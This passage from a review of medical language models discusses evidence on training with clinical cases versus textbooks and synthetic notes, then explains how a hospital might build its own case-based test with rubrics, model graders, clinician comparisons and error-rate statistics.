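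Much of the didactic copies' deficit therefore reflects poor general skill at answering this kind of request. The clinical copies scored only 9 points higher than the official versions for Qwen and 13 for Llama, which is within the margin of error for 100 cases. On writing discharge instructions, the only task with a long open answer, the official versions did about as well as the clinical copies (2.51 against 2.53 for Qwen, and 2.58 against 2.45 for Llama). The official versions had far more training than the copies, so this isn't a controlled comparison, but it shows how well a model can do without extra patient records.

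The difference in medication scores is harder to dismiss, with the clinical copy of Qwen at 30.2 and the official version at 16.0. But the clinical copy may have learned which drugs this hospital usually prescribes and how its staff write drug names, rather than which drugs a patient needs.

The wrong answers give little support to the "knowing-doing gap" either. Fan and colleagues assigned each of Qwen's wrong answers one main cause, and about 70% were knowledge errors whatever the training text. The didactic copy made 273 errors, 195 of them from lack of knowledge, and the clinical copy made 261, 182 of them from lack of knowledge. Errors from other causes were nearly equal, at 78 and 79. The clinical copy did better only because it made fewer knowledge errors, although didactic text is supposed to be the better source of knowledge. Fan and colleagues suggest that a model remembers facts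 better after applying them to patients. That may be true, but it would be an improvement in recall rather than in reasoning, as was claimed.

Both models were also small, with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They still lacked a lot of medical knowledge, so their errors may do little to explain why a much larger model makes mistakes.

### Cases with the reasoning written out

Hospital notes are also limited as training material because they record what doctors concluded but rarely how they got there. A doctor might write that the woman has a clot and will start a blood thinner, without explaining why they ruled out a torn muscle. Frick and colleagues suggest this is one reason models tend to jump straight from a note to an answer. If so, adding more notes wouldn't help much unless someone also supplied the reasoning.

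They tested this by having Qwen3 models of several sizes predict each patient's discharge diagnosis codes, typically about a dozen, from what was known on arrival. One group of models trained on 7,299 admissions with the correct codes. A second group trained on the same data plus step-by-step reasoning written by three language models. Software accepted a reasoning step only if its result agreed well enough with a medical encyclopedia or the patient's recorded codes. The scores below are the average F1 over 830 codes, so a rare disease counts as much as a common one.

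| Model size (parameters) | No extra training | Cases and codes | Cases, codes and reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 0.1 | 3.5 | 10.4 |
| 8 billion | 5.0 | 11.3 | 13.0 |
| 14 billion | 11.2 | 14.5 | 18.2 |
| 32 billion | 13.1 | 16.6 | 20.9 |

Training on real cases labeled only with the correct codes raised the score at every model size, and adding the reasoning raised it further. For the two larger models, the reasoning added slightly more than the cases did. But adding the reasoning lowered the 8-billion-parameter model's pooled score, which is dominated by common codes, from 44.1 to 39.8.

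Part of the gain from cases came from learning the hospital's coding conventions. Hospitals use special codes to record that a patient takes a certain drug long-term. The 8-billion-parameter model scored zero on these codes before training on cases and codes, and 65.0 afterward. It could presumably already read a list of medicines, but it hadn't been trained on the hospital's practice of coding them. Fan and colleagues' experiment has no control like this, so nobody can tell how much of its gain came from learning similar conventions.

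Models can also memorize information about individual patients. In 18% of Frick and colleagues' test admissions, the patient also appeared in the training data. For these patients, the model found 66.8% of the chronic illnesses recorded in the earlier admission but 24.7% of those not recorded there. Some of that difference may arise because doctors mention long-standing illnesses more clearly in later notes. The main gains remained when Frick and colleagues left these patients out.

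Training on cases didn't reliably make the larger models better at diagnosis itself. After training with reasoning, the 8-billion-parameter model put the correct diagnosis first in 53.9% of cases, up from 45.5%, but the 14-billion model fell from 49.0% to 46.6% and the 32-billion model from 50.5% to 36.0%. The 32-billion model did list the correct diagnosis among its top three more often than before. Frick and colleagues chose the version of each model that did best on codes, which partly explains the drop. Doctors who read a sample of the machine-written reasoning also found that the software's checks had not improved it.

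Published case reports contain reasoning written by doctors. Wu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *MedCaseReasoning*, started with the 99,000 reports on PubMed Central and used language models to select those that discuss several possible diagnoses and give enough detail to decide between them. This left 14,489 cases, of which 13,092 were for training. Four physicians checked 100 of the cases and judged the diagnosis faithful to the report and reasonable to infer in 92% of them. The doctors' arguments were in list form, so each model rewrote them as continuous text before being trained on them. Using the same model for both steps kept a stronger model's knowledge out of the training text.

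The table shows how often each model named the right diagnosis in a single attempt on 897 new case reports and on 302 *New England Journal of Medicine* case conferences that were not in the training set.

| Model | New case reports, before | After | Journal conferences, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 17.4% | 24.9% | 7.0% | 12.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 16.1% | 27.8% | 7.0% | 16.9% |
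| MedReason-8B | 24.8% | 30.3% | 16.9% | 17.9% |

Unlike the hospital tasks in Fan and colleagues' experiment, the journal conferences came from a different source than the training cases and were often much longer. Llama's score on them more than doubled, so these small models learned something that carried over to unfamiliar cases. The models' reasoning also covered more of the points the doctors made, with Qwen's coverage rising from 32% to 49%.

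MedReason-8B's results cast doubt on whether the real cases were essential. Its developers trained Llama 3.1 8B on medical reasoning written by a language model. The resulting model scored 16.9% on the journal conferences, the same as Llama after training on 13,092 published cases. Training MedReason on those cases too added only one point. Some of MedReason's earlier training questions probably also described patients, but they came without doctors' case reports. Practice in working through medical problems may therefore matter more than whether the patients were real.

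Wu and colleagues didn't train a comparison model on the same amount of textbook material, so their results can't separate the effect of cases from that of extra training in general. *From Answers to Arguments* (2026), which uses the same case reports, warns that a model fine-tuned on their reasoning may only imitate its surface features. Such a model might learn to write "we first considered" and "this was ruled out" without getting better at ruling out diagnoses. The higher scores on the journal conferences make it unlikely that the models learned only imitation, but the fine-tuned models still did far worse than OpenAI's o3, a general-purpose model, which scored 43.0%.

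### Training on a whole hospital group's records

If a shortage of records were the main problem, a model trained on a very large number of them should do well. Jiang and colleagues trained such a model, Lang1, from scratch on 80 billion tokens of NYU Langone's records and 627 billion tokens of web text, in sizes of up to 7 billion parameters. They tested it on five predictions that matter for running a hospital, such as whether a patient would return within 30 days.

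The score is called AUROC. For a yes-or-no outcome, it is the probability that the model gives a higher risk to a random patient who had the outcome than to a random patient who didn't. Random guessing scores 50%. The table compares the 1-billion-parameter version of Lang1 with Llama 3.2 1B, a general-purpose model of similar size, before and after fine-tuning on labelled examples of each task.

| Prediction | Lang1, before | Lang1, after | Llama, before | Llama, after |
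|---|---|---|---|---|
| Return within 30 days | 48% | 77% | 56% | 72% |
| Death in hospital | 56% | 96% | 62% | 95% |
| Length of stay | 55% | 77% | 49% | 73% |
| Burden of chronic illness | 54% | 90% | 52% | 88% |
| Insurance refusal | 43% | 87% | 38% | 85% |

After training on billions of words from patient records, Lang1 still scored close to chance on all five tasks, although its scores on general reading comprehension rose steadily during the same training. Fine-tuning then added between 22 and 44 points. After fine-tuning, Lang1 led Llama by only one to five points in these results, though the article's abstract gives a range of 3.6 to 6.8. Training on the records did make fine-tuning more efficient, and Lang1's lead was larger when labelled examples were scarce.

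Jiang and colleagues conclude that predicting the next word of a note doesn't teach a model to predict how the patient's stay will turn out, and that the model needs examples of that task. Small models often can't answer questions before they are fine-tuned, so a larger model might have learned more from the records alone. The tasks are also far from a full case analysis, and the researchers cut each note to 512 tokens for fine-tuning.

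Lang1's results on another hospital's patients weaken the objection about familiarity. Fine-tuning on readmissions in New York raised its score on readmissions in MIMIC-III, whose patients are from Boston, from 51.6% to 66.4%. That is almost as high as its score after fine-tuning on the Boston patients themselves (67.7%). It therefore learned more about readmission than one hospital's habits. Fan and colleagues' models might also have kept some of their gains at a second hospital, but they weren't tested at one.

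Without fine-tuning, large general-purpose models had uneven results on the same five prediction tasks. Their best score for death in hospital was 94.2%, less than two points below Lang1's. On the other four tasks, none scored above 71.7%, and they trailed Lang1 most on insurance refusals. General medical knowledge can be used to judge how sick a patient is, but public text contains little about insurers' behaviour or hospitals' discharge routines. Missing records therefore seem to matter most for facts about how institutions work.

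Much larger models have also been trained on hospital records. *A generalist medical language model for disease diagnosis assistance* (2025) presents MedFound, a 176-billion-parameter model trained on medical texts and real clinical records. Its developers then taught it to reason like physicians and aligned it with standard clinical practice. MedFound did better than other models on common and rare diseases and on patients from outside its training sources. The combined training worked, but these results don't separate the effect of the clinical records from that of the later steps.

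### Invented patients

Because real patient records are hard to share, several groups use language models to write artificial ones. *A Pipeline for Generating Longitudinal Synthetic Clinical Notes Using Large Language Models* (2026) provides notes for 70 invented patients, with 20 to 50 notes covering each patient's whole hospital stay. Anyone can use the notes without a privacy agreement.

Artificial clinical notes have helped with simple language tasks. In *A Multi-Agent Pipeline for Source-Grounded Synthetic Note Generation from Longitudinal Structured EHR* (2026), a small model was trained to recognise which section of a note a paragraph belongs to. It reached 97.2% accuracy with 100 real notes plus artificial ones, which was better than with the real notes alone. *SynGP500* (2025) reports that invented notes from Australian general practice improved a model's ability to pick out medical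 terms by about 15% to 18%. But the test notes were also invented, and a comparison with real ones was still waiting for ethics approval.

Neither task involves diagnosing or treating anyone. Artificial notes may also lack the examination findings and reasoning that case analysis needs most. The first of these projects built its notes from coded records, and the clinicians who reviewed them found that a note could match its source and still lack clinical detail, because codes contain few examination findings and no reasoning. A language model can fill in such details, but only from what it already knows, so researchers can't use its invented patients to learn how often real illnesses differ from their textbook descriptions.

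The best test would be to train one model on real notes and another on artificial ones, then try both on real patients. *Systematic Evaluation of the Quality of Synthetic Clinical Notes Rephrased by LLMs* (2026) has enough data for this, with rewritten MIMIC notes and task groups of 18,000 to 122,000 patients. However, it tests each model only on the kind of note it was trained on, because differences in writing style could distort a comparison across the two kinds. That is a sensible way to measure whether rewriting loses information, but a hospital would need to know how a model trained on artificial notes performs on real ones.

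### An experiment that could decide

The evidence so far supports a narrower claim than the fifth. Small models get better at hospital tasks when they train on similar tasks, and better at diagnosing published cases when they train on worked examples. None of the experiments shows that a lack of real cases causes the weakness in larger models. On the big licensing exams, general-purpose models score about as well on questions about patients as on questions about facts, and Buckley and colleagues conclude that the best of them now rival expert physicians at diagnosing from text. Outsiders can't check how many cases those models trained on, but their developers evidently got these results without first solving the shortage of public hospital records.

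At least three other explanations fit the results as well as missing cases do. Models may not know the form of answer that hospital tasks require. They may have had too little practice applying what they know to patients, real or invented. Or they may lack the reasoning that doctors leave out of their notes. To tell these explanations apart, a research group could make five copies of one strong base model and train each on the same amount of a different kind of text.

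| Training text | What it provides |
|---|---|
| Textbook passages and short questions | Medical facts |
| The same facts, plus instructions and answer categories for the hospital tasks | Facts and familiarity with the test |
| Invented patients based on the same textbooks | Practice in applying facts |
| Real hospital records with their outcomes | Real cases |
| The same records with doctors' reasoning added | Real cases and worked reasoning |

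All five copies should then analyse patients from a second hospital and make some decisions that none of them had practised. If real cases matter in themselves, the copy trained on real records should clearly outperform the one trained on invented patients. If the two do equally well, the benefit comes from practice, which developers can provide without real records. If a page of instructions and categories closes most of the gap, the models mainly needed to know what the hospital was asking for. A large gain from the added reasoning would mean that the problem is that notes leave out reasoning.

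The test would have to be much bigger than Fan and colleagues'. To detect a rise from 75% to 80% reliably, it would need about 1,100 patients for each copy, or somewhat fewer if all the copies are tested on the same patients. The group should also repeat the training several times. When Frick and colleagues trained their 8-billion model three times, its pooled score varied by about four points from run to run, enough to hide a modest effect or be mistaken for one.

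Getting the data would probably be harder than paying for the computing. Researchers would have to persuade a second hospital to open its records and pay doctors to record the reasoning they normally don't write down. Jiang and colleagues put the computing cost of training the 1-billion-parameter version of Lang1 from scratch at about $180,000, and fine-tuning an existing model of that size costs far less.

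## Designing a case-based test

A hospital choosing a model needs to find out how often the model would fail at a particular job, and whether those failures come from missing or misapplied knowledge. It does not have to settle why models in general fail on cases. Published benchmarks rarely show the rate or the cause of failure for a given hospital's job, but their designers have already met most of the problems a hospital would face in building its own test.

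### The job and its users

Suppose a hospital wants a model to read the record of each patient who arrives in its emergency department and give the doctor a list of possible diagnoses, the medical tests to order next and a first treatment plan. This use determines much of the test's design. Each case should include only what is in the record when the patient arrives, and the model's answers should be written for a doctor and scored on the treatment plan as well as the diagnosis. A test for a model that advises patients at home would need different cases and would also have to score plain language.

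A list of real tasks helps the hospital check that it has described the whole job. For *MedHELM*, Bedi, Cui and colleagues (2025) drew up such a list at Stanford and asked 29 clinicians from 14 specialties to comment on it. The clinicians rated its coverage at 4.21 out of 5, and their suggestions helped expand it from 98 tasks to 121, in 22 groups. The emergency department's job combines several of these tasks, including listing possible diagnoses, interpreting laboratory results and checking for drug interactions.

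Each task then has to become something a model can answer and a grader can mark. Stanford HAI's *Holistic Evaluation of Large Language Models for Medical Applications* gives an example from an earlier version of MedHELM. The model receives a note about a 70-year-old man and must calculate his HAS-BLED score, which counts risk factors for bleeding. He gets four points, for his age, a blood pressure of 172/114, unstable clotting tests and an earlier bleed that required a transfusion. The note also mentions that he doesn't drink and has a healthy liver, but these facts add no points. GPT-4o answered 4 and the small Qwen2.5-7B answered 3.

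MedHELM covers all 22 groups of tasks with 35 benchmarks, but 15 of the groups have only one benchmark. Nine models from 2024 and early 2025 scored 0.74 to 0.85 on writing clinical notes, 0.61 to 0.76 on supporting clinical decisions, and 0.53 to 0.63 on administration. As with BRIDGE, these averages mix different measures, so the lower scores don't prove that models are worse at decisions than at notes. A hospital would learn more from the individual benchmarks closest to the task it needs done.

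### Cases from the hospital's own records

Published cases may be in a model's training data, and they often come from another health system. *InclusionMed* (2026) assembled 1,034 tasks from five benchmarks and identified the country in 338 of them, of which 318 were from the United States. A plan that suits an American hospital may call for a scanner or a drug that another hospital doesn't have.

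The hospital can avoid both problems by using its own records from after the models' training data ends, and by keeping the test private. Bedi and colleagues withheld 14 of the MedHELM datasets to protect privacy and keep them out of training data. Rewording public cases is a weaker safeguard, because a model may still match a reworded case to the original in its training data. Using patient records also limits which models the hospital can test. Stanford's researchers could use only models available inside their secure system.

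The cases should be a random sample of arrivals, since doctors who pick cases by hand tend to pick memorable ones. Such a sample will include few rare emergencies, so the hospital needs an additional set of them, scored separately. Someone must also remove everything staff wrote after the decision, including any final diagnosis in a heading.

Two or three specialists who know how the patient's illness developed can provide a better answer key than the original doctor's decision, which may have been wrong. The specialists also have to check that a reader could reach the answer from the text supplied. In one MedHELM dataset, some reference answers contained facts from the patient's record that the models had never received.

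*MLB* (He, Bi and colleagues, 2026) describes a large test built from Chinese sources, including hospital records and online consultations. For the diagnosis questions, clinicians looked for the relevant findings in several records per patient, some of which contradicted each other. A panel of 300 physicians reviewed the test, with two reading each question.

He and colleagues then chose the final 4,250 questions by difficulty, aiming for 30% hard, 50% medium and 20% easy. A multiple-choice question counted as hard if at least two of five trial models got it wrong. That selection separates good models from weak ones, but a score on the resulting test doesn't estimate how often a model would succeed with ordinary patients. A hospital needs that estimate, so its test should keep easy cases in their natural proportion.

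### Knowledge questions that match the cases

To separate recall from application, the hospital can write a few knowledge questions for each case about the facts it requires. For the woman with the swollen calf, it might ask how doctors treat a clot in a vein, whether her type of contraceptive raises the risk of clots, and which painkillers are dangerous with a blood thinner. The model should answer each question in a separate conversation, so the questions don't give away the diagnosis.

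Suppose the results for 200 cases looked like this:

| | Passed the case | Failed the case |
|---|---|---|
| All knowledge questions right | 150 | 30 |
| At least one knowledge question wrong | 10 | 10 |

The model passed 160 of the 200 cases (80%). In 10 of the 40 cases it failed, it also gave a wrong answer about a fact the case required. In the other 30, it answered every question about the required facts correctly. Those 30 failures show a gap between recalling facts and applying them, unless the model was missing a fact that the questions didn't cover. Clinicians should answer both sets of questions too, because they also fail cases whose facts they know.

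A gap between two scores is hard to interpret unless the questions are matched. He and colleagues report a "translational gap" because Kimi-K2, the best model on MLB's patient-service questions, scored 61.3% on them and 73.2% on medical knowledge. But the patient-service questions cover other subjects, such as which hospital department a patient should visit. Kimi-K2 scored 78.8% on the tasks that support doctors, which include diagnosis, and seven of the ten models did better on those tasks than on knowledge. Those tasks had open answers and a different marking scheme, so the higher scores don't show that applying knowledge is easier than recalling it.

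### Different lengths and open answers

Each case should come in several lengths, with the same question every time. ObGynLongBench compared key evidence with a full record, but the key evidence also told the model which facts mattered. Three versions would separate the two effects:

- half a page with the facts that a specialist considers relevant
- the full record up to the moment of decision
- the full record with the half-page of relevant facts at the top

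If a model does worse on the third version than on the half-page, the extra text itself is lowering its performance. If it does better on the third version than on the plain full record, it has trouble picking out the relevant facts, and better search tools or a doctor's summary might help.

The test should require free-text answers, because emergency doctors don't get a list of options to choose from. The prompt should include a worked example of the expected reply, since models otherwise lose marks for formatting. Stanford HAI reports that Gemini 1.5 Pro and a small Microsoft model often scored poorly because they declined to answer sensitive questions or ignored the required format. The hospital should count refusals separately from wrong answers, because a confident mistake can injure a patient, which is worse than the inconvenience of a refusal.

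### Clinicians on the same cases

A model's score of 80% is hard to interpret until clinicians have tried the same cases. *Benchmarking large language models and clinicians using locally generated primary healthcare vignettes* (Mwaniki, Musau and colleagues, 2026) compared five models with 51 medical graduates in Kenya, more than half of whom had under a year of experience. The researchers drew 507 scenarios, across 12 areas of care, from thousands that nurses in three counties had written from their own work. Six experienced family physicians rated the answers from 1 to 5 (best) on 11 scales, without being told who had written them.

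| Scale | Clinicians | Five models |
|---|---|---|
| Follows medical guidelines | 2.86 | 4.25–4.72 |
| Leaves out nothing critical | 2.58 | 4.16–4.68 |
| Unlikely to cause harm | 3.68 | 4.54–4.81 |
| Contains nothing unnecessary | 4.28 | 4.25–4.35 |
| Avoids demographic bias | 4.86 | 4.91–4.94 |

OpenAI's o3 had the highest average on most scales, but all five models, including MedGemma, scored close together. Most of the gaps between models and clinicians are far too large to be due to chance. Senior Kenyan doctors, reading advice on paper, considered the models' advice more complete and safer than that of mostly junior colleagues.

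The ratings don't show that the models were better clinicians, because the two groups had different instructions. The clinicians wrote by hand, as if advising a nurse, and could leave out what any nurse knows. The prompt told the models to answer as a professor of primary healthcare in Kenya and to draw on local guidelines. The clinicians' median answer had 100 words, while the models' medians ranged from 377 words for DeepSeek-R1 to 1,015 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. The extra length may have raised the models' ratings and shown raters which answers came from models. Mwaniki and colleagues acknowledge both problems and warn against reading the scores as evidence of better care.

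The raters also often disagreed. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, agreement between two physicians rating the same clinicians' answers ranged from 0.07 to 0.55, depending on what they were judging. For the models' answers, it ranged from −0.10 to 0.40, probably partly because most models' answers got a 4 or 5, which leaves few differences to agree on. Averages over 507 scenarios can still be fairly stable, but a single rating is weak evidence of whether a particular answer was safe. The ratings also don't show how often anyone had the right diagnosis.

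A hospital can make its comparison fairer by giving clinicians and models the same record, instructions and word limit. The comparison should include doctors with the same experience as those who would normally make the decision. If doctors will use the model's advice in practice, another group should work through the cases with its help.

### Marking an open answer

Rating scales leave each rater to decide what a good answer contains. A rubric settles that in advance. The best-known example is HealthBench, which OpenAI released in May 2025. According to *ClinConsensus* (2026), 262 physicians wrote 48,562 criteria for its 5,000 health conversations, with a median of 11 per conversation. The model writes the next reply, and GPT-4.1 decides which criteria it meets. As HTN's *OpenAI introduces HealthBench benchmark for evaluating capabilities of health AI systems* (2025) explains, the score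 compares the points earned with the most that a reply could earn:

score = points for all criteria met / sum of the positive points.

Harmful content carries negative points. A rubric of this kind for the woman with the swollen calf might look like this:

| Criterion | Points |
|---|---|
| Names a leg clot that may have reached the lungs as the leading diagnosis | +8 |
| Orders a scan to confirm it | +6 |
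| Starts a blood thinner after checking her risk of bleeding | +6 |
| Addresses the contraceptive | +5 |
| Recommends ibuprofen for the pain, which makes bleeding on a blood thinner more likely | −8 |

The positive points add up to 25. An answer that gets everything right except the contraceptive scores 20/25, or 80%. One that meets all the positive criteria but also recommends ibuprofen scores 17/25, or 68%. Both scores look moderately good, and averaging them with 198 others would hide the errors. The hospital should therefore also report how many answers left out an essential step and how many contained dangerous advice, sorted by how serious the harm could be. A case would pass only if the answer included every essential step and nothing seriously harmful.

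Vague criteria lead to inconsistent marking. *Are LLMs Ready to Assist Physicians?* (2026) uses a language model to draft rubrics and gives it rules that doctors could follow too. Each criterion must have a yes-or-no answer and refer to actual values in the record, so "Correctly cites creatinine as 0.9 mg/dL" is acceptable but "mentions the creatinine value" is not. At least one criterion must concern reasoning or a recommendation. For decisions that affect safety, one criterion must check that a particular dangerous recommendation is absent. If experts could reasonably disagree about the conclusion, the criterion should assess the reasoning instead.

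Rubrics reward long answers, so HealthBench Professional, OpenAI's newer test for clinicians' questions, deducts 1.47 points for every 500 characters beyond 2,000. A 5,000-character answer loses almost nine points out of 100. A hospital could simply set a length limit based on how much a doctor has time to read between patients.

### Language models as graders

A test with 200 cases, five answers per case and ten criteria per answer requires 10,000 grading decisions for each model. Developers usually have another language model make these decisions. To check this grader, at least two doctors mark each answer in a sample without seeing the grader's marks. The hospital can then compare how closely the grader agrees with the doctors to how closely the doctors agree with each other.

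Simple percentages exaggerate agreement. If an answer typically meets 80% of its criteria, a grader that always says "met" will be right 80% of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance).

He and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3-14B, on 19,000 marking decisions by experts. On answers that automatic graders had disagreed about, the trained model matched the experts 92.1% of the time, up from 71.0% before training. Its kappa was 0.81, which implies that chance alone would have produced about 58% agreement. GPT-5 matched the experts 66.3% of the time, but it seems to have been strict rather than erratic. The experts had also awarded nearly every point that GPT-5 did, but GPT-5 awarded only 54% of the points that they did. Clearer instructions might correct much of this strictness.

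The MedHELM team used a jury of three models, GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Llama 3.3 70B, to rate each answer for accuracy, completeness and clarity. The jury's agreement with clinicians was 0.47 on a scale up to 1, compared with 0.43 between clinicians. This is thin evidence for Bedi and colleagues' conclusion that the jury can stand in for clinicians. They checked only 56 answers, and the confidence interval for the jury's agreement runs from 0.10 to 0.69. On the 31 answers that were clinical notes, the jury's agreement was 0.31, below both the clinicians' 0.46 and the 0.45 of ROUGE, which only counts shared words. They also compared the jury with the average of several clinicians, but compared clinicians with each other one to one. Averaging cancels out some individual quirks, which favours the jury. All three jurors were also among the nine models being tested, so they sometimes rated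 their own answers.

A grader can also be reliable for one part of a case and poor for another. *MedQA-CS* (Yao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) is modelled on a practical exam in which US medical students used to examine actors playing patients. In one of its 44 cases, a 46-year-old man has chest pain. The model asks him questions, chooses and justifies physical examinations, explains its thinking to him, and lists possible diagnoses with the evidence for each. It also has to respond when he asks whether he is going to die. GPT-4 marked each part, and three experts marked the same answers.

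| Part of the exam | Correlation between GPT-4 and the experts | Correlation between pairs of experts |
|---|---|---|
| Asking questions | 0.90 | 0.77–0.89 |
| Physical examination | 0.92 | 0.94–0.99 |
| Explaining things to the patient | 0.47 | 0.86–0.89 |
| Diagnosis | 0.78 | 0.88–0.95 |

Yao and colleagues attribute the low figure for explanations to the subjective nature of the task. But the experts agreed well with each other on explanations, so GPT-4 probably missed something that doctors recognise. GPT-4o did better on them, at 0.76. The experts seem to have marked only about ten cases, so all these figures are rough. A correlation also doesn't show whether a grader is lenient. If GPT-4 had given every answer 15 points too many, its correlation with the experts would have been the same.

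Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, has the highest average score on MedQA-CS, at 62.4. This is far below the exam scores of models from that generation, but the two aren't directly comparable because MedQA-CS awards rubric points rather than counting correct answers. For example, a sensible question to the patient earns nothing if it doesn't match one on the examiners' list. The test also ends at diagnosis and doesn't cover treatment plans.

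The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark* reports that, in OpenAI's check of HealthBench, GPT-4.1 agreed with doctors about as well as doctors agreed with each other. That is a low standard if the doctors often disagree, as they did in Kenya. The hospital should look at dangerous errors separately, because a grader can agree very well with doctors overall and still miss most of these errors. Doctors should read every answer the grader flags as harmful, along with a random sample of those it doesn't.

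### Current scores on advice and on action

HealthBench no longer separates models well. In 2025, GPT-4o scored 32.0% and GPT-5 scored 67.2%, according to a chart from OpenAI. The InclusionMed team later ran eight models from late 2026 on it, including both flagships and small models. The standard deviation of their scores was at most four points, and the team dropped the benchmark.

HealthBench Professional is a harder test, made up of 525 conversations in which clinicians ask for help. In about a third of them, physicians were deliberately trying to make the model fail (Hicks, Trofimov and colleagues, 2026). Physicians from the relevant specialty also answered the same questions, with web access and no time limit. In April 2026, the physicians scored 43.7, GPT-5.4 scored 48.1, and the same model in ChatGPT for Clinicians scored 59.0, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT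 for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks*. By November, GPT-6 Astra's scores in the separate categories implied an overall score of about 64.

InclusionMed breaks down the newer results by type of task and adds PhysicianBench, in which a model must carry out a doctor's instructions in a simulated health record. PhysicianBench has 100 cases with 670 checkpoints in total, and a model passes a case only if it passes every checkpoint in it.

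| Model | Medical understanding | Clinical decisions | Diagnosis | Treatment | PhysicianBench cases passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 63.7 | 63.6 | 67.7 | 63.3 | 46% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 64.6 | 62.9 | 64.4 | 62.1 | 40% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 62.7 | 59.5 | 62.9 | 58.4 | 61% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 60.6 | 57.5 | 60.8 | 55.5 | 62% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 60.4 | 52.8 | 59.4 | 53.8 | 59% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 59.5 | 51.2 | 56.8 | 39.1 | 55% |

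The top ten models all scored lower on clinical decisions than on medical understanding, and lower on treatment than on diagnosis. The gap between understanding and decisions ranges from 0.1 points for GPT-6 Astra to 9.2 for Kimi K3. This fits the claim that models apply knowledge less well than they recall it, and suggests that the best model does both almost equally well. But the categories contain different conversations with different rubrics, so one may be harder than the other.

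OpenAI's models lead on HealthBench Professional and trail on PhysicianBench. This may be entirely because giving good advice and carrying it out correctly in a record are different skills. But OpenAI also created HealthBench Professional, and one of its models grades the answers. *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* describes how OpenAI uses the test to measure its own progress, so its models may have become especially good at meeting the rubrics' criteria. A hospital can't rule that out from the published scores, which is another reason to write its own rubrics.

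Claude Fable 5.1 passed about 91% of the checkpoints in PhysicianBench but only 62% of the cases. With 100 cases, the margin of error on that 62% is almost ten percentage points, so the test can't rank the top three models.

### How many cases and how many runs

The emergency department has now tested a model on 200 cases, and the model has passed 160. For a pass rate *p* on *n* cases, the 95% margin of error is roughly

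1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*) = 1.96 × √(0.8 × 0.2/200) = 0.055.

The true rate could therefore plausibly be anywhere from 74.5% to 85.5%. If the hospital had decided beforehand that it needed a rate of at least 75%, this result would fall just short of showing that the model met that standard. Halving the margin takes four times as many cases. If 40 of the patients were over 75 and the model passed 80% of their cases too, the margin for that group would be 12 points, so a test of this size could easily miss a serious weakness with elderly patients.

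Detecting rare, dangerous errors requires far more cases. Suppose doctors find no serious error in 300 answers. If the true error rate is *r*, the chance of this result is (1 − *r*)³⁰⁰, which falls to 5% when *r* is about 1%. So finding no serious errors in 300 cases is still compatible with a serious error in one patient out of 100. In a department with 20,000 arrivals a year, that would be 200 patients. To lower this limit to one in 1,000, the hospital would need about 3,000 cases without a serious error.

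A single run also can't show whether a model is consistent, because most models give somewhat different answers when asked again. Two models might each pass 160 of the 200 cases in one run. If one always passes the same 160 and the other has an 80% chance of passing each case, the first will pass 160 cases in all five of five runs, but the second will pass only about 66 in all five (0.8⁵ × 200).

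The hospital could look for what the consistent model's 40 failures have in common and avoid using it for similar patients. The other model's errors could affect any patient, but asking it the same question several times and comparing the answers would expose many of them.

Real models fall somewhere between these extremes. On HealthBench, scores dropped by a third when only a model's worst answers counted, according to *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025). On MLB, a model answers each multiple-choice question three times, with the options shuffled, and gets credit only if all three answers are right. A model that was right 85% of the time, with independent errors, would score 61% under this rule. Kimi-K2 scored about that on the patient-service questions, so its accuracy on a single attempt may have been much higher.

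Repeating runs on the same patients doesn't replace adding more patients. Running the consistent model five times gives the same 160 passes each time, and the margin of error stays at 5.5 points. Runs are cheap, though, and Bedi and colleagues estimated that testing nine models on all 35 MedHELM benchmarks would cost at most about $11,700. Clinicians' time is harder to find. At the Kenyan pace of 10 to 15 minutes per scenario, one doctor would need 33 to 50 hours to answer 200 cases, not counting the time to write rubrics and mark answers.

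## Trials and rules before a model is used in care

In a written case, somebody has already collected and written down the facts. In care, a patient or clinician has to supply the facts, understand the model's answer and notice when it is wrong. The woman with the swollen calf might tell a chatbot only that her leg hurts, because she sees no connection with her flight or her contraceptive. If the chatbot suggested a pulled muscle, she would have little reason to doubt it.

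### Members of the public with a chatbot

An Oxford study by Bean, Payne and colleagues, *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (*Nature Medicine*, 2026), measured how much goes wrong at these steps. The researchers recruited 1,298 adults in the UK to play patients. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, such as a student with a sudden, very severe headache. They agreed on the best course of action for each, using a five-point scale from self-care to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that could explain the symptoms.

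Participants chose a course of action and named the conditions they had considered. The researchers randomly assigned them to consult GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, or to use whatever they would normally use at home, mostly web search or their own knowledge. Each of the four groups gave 600 responses between August and October 2024.

When given the full scenario directly, the models named at least one relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and the right course of action in 56.3%. People who consulted the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and the right action in fewer than 44.2%. They chose the right action about as often as the control group, but the control group had 1.76 times their odds of naming a relevant condition.

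| Relevant condition named | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| By the model alone | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| At some point in the conversation | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| In the participant's final answer | Under 34.5% | Under 34.5% | Under 34.5% |

Some of the loss happened because participants left out facts. Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations and found that 16 began with incomplete information. The participant mentioned further symptoms later in only seven of those. The rest of the loss came after the model had answered. Only 34% of the conditions the models suggested were on the doctors' lists, and participants couldn't tell which to keep. Their final lists were hardly more accurate, at 38.7%. The models were also inconsistent. Two people described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar words, but one was told to seek emergency care and the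 other to lie down in a dark room.

Neither exam questions nor simulated patients predicted these results. On MedQA questions about the same conditions, a model could score over 80% while the people using it scored below 20% on the matching scenario. When another language model played the patient, that model named a relevant condition in 60.7% of cases, but it did well on different scenarios than people did. MIRA's good results with simulated patients may therefore not carry over to real ones.

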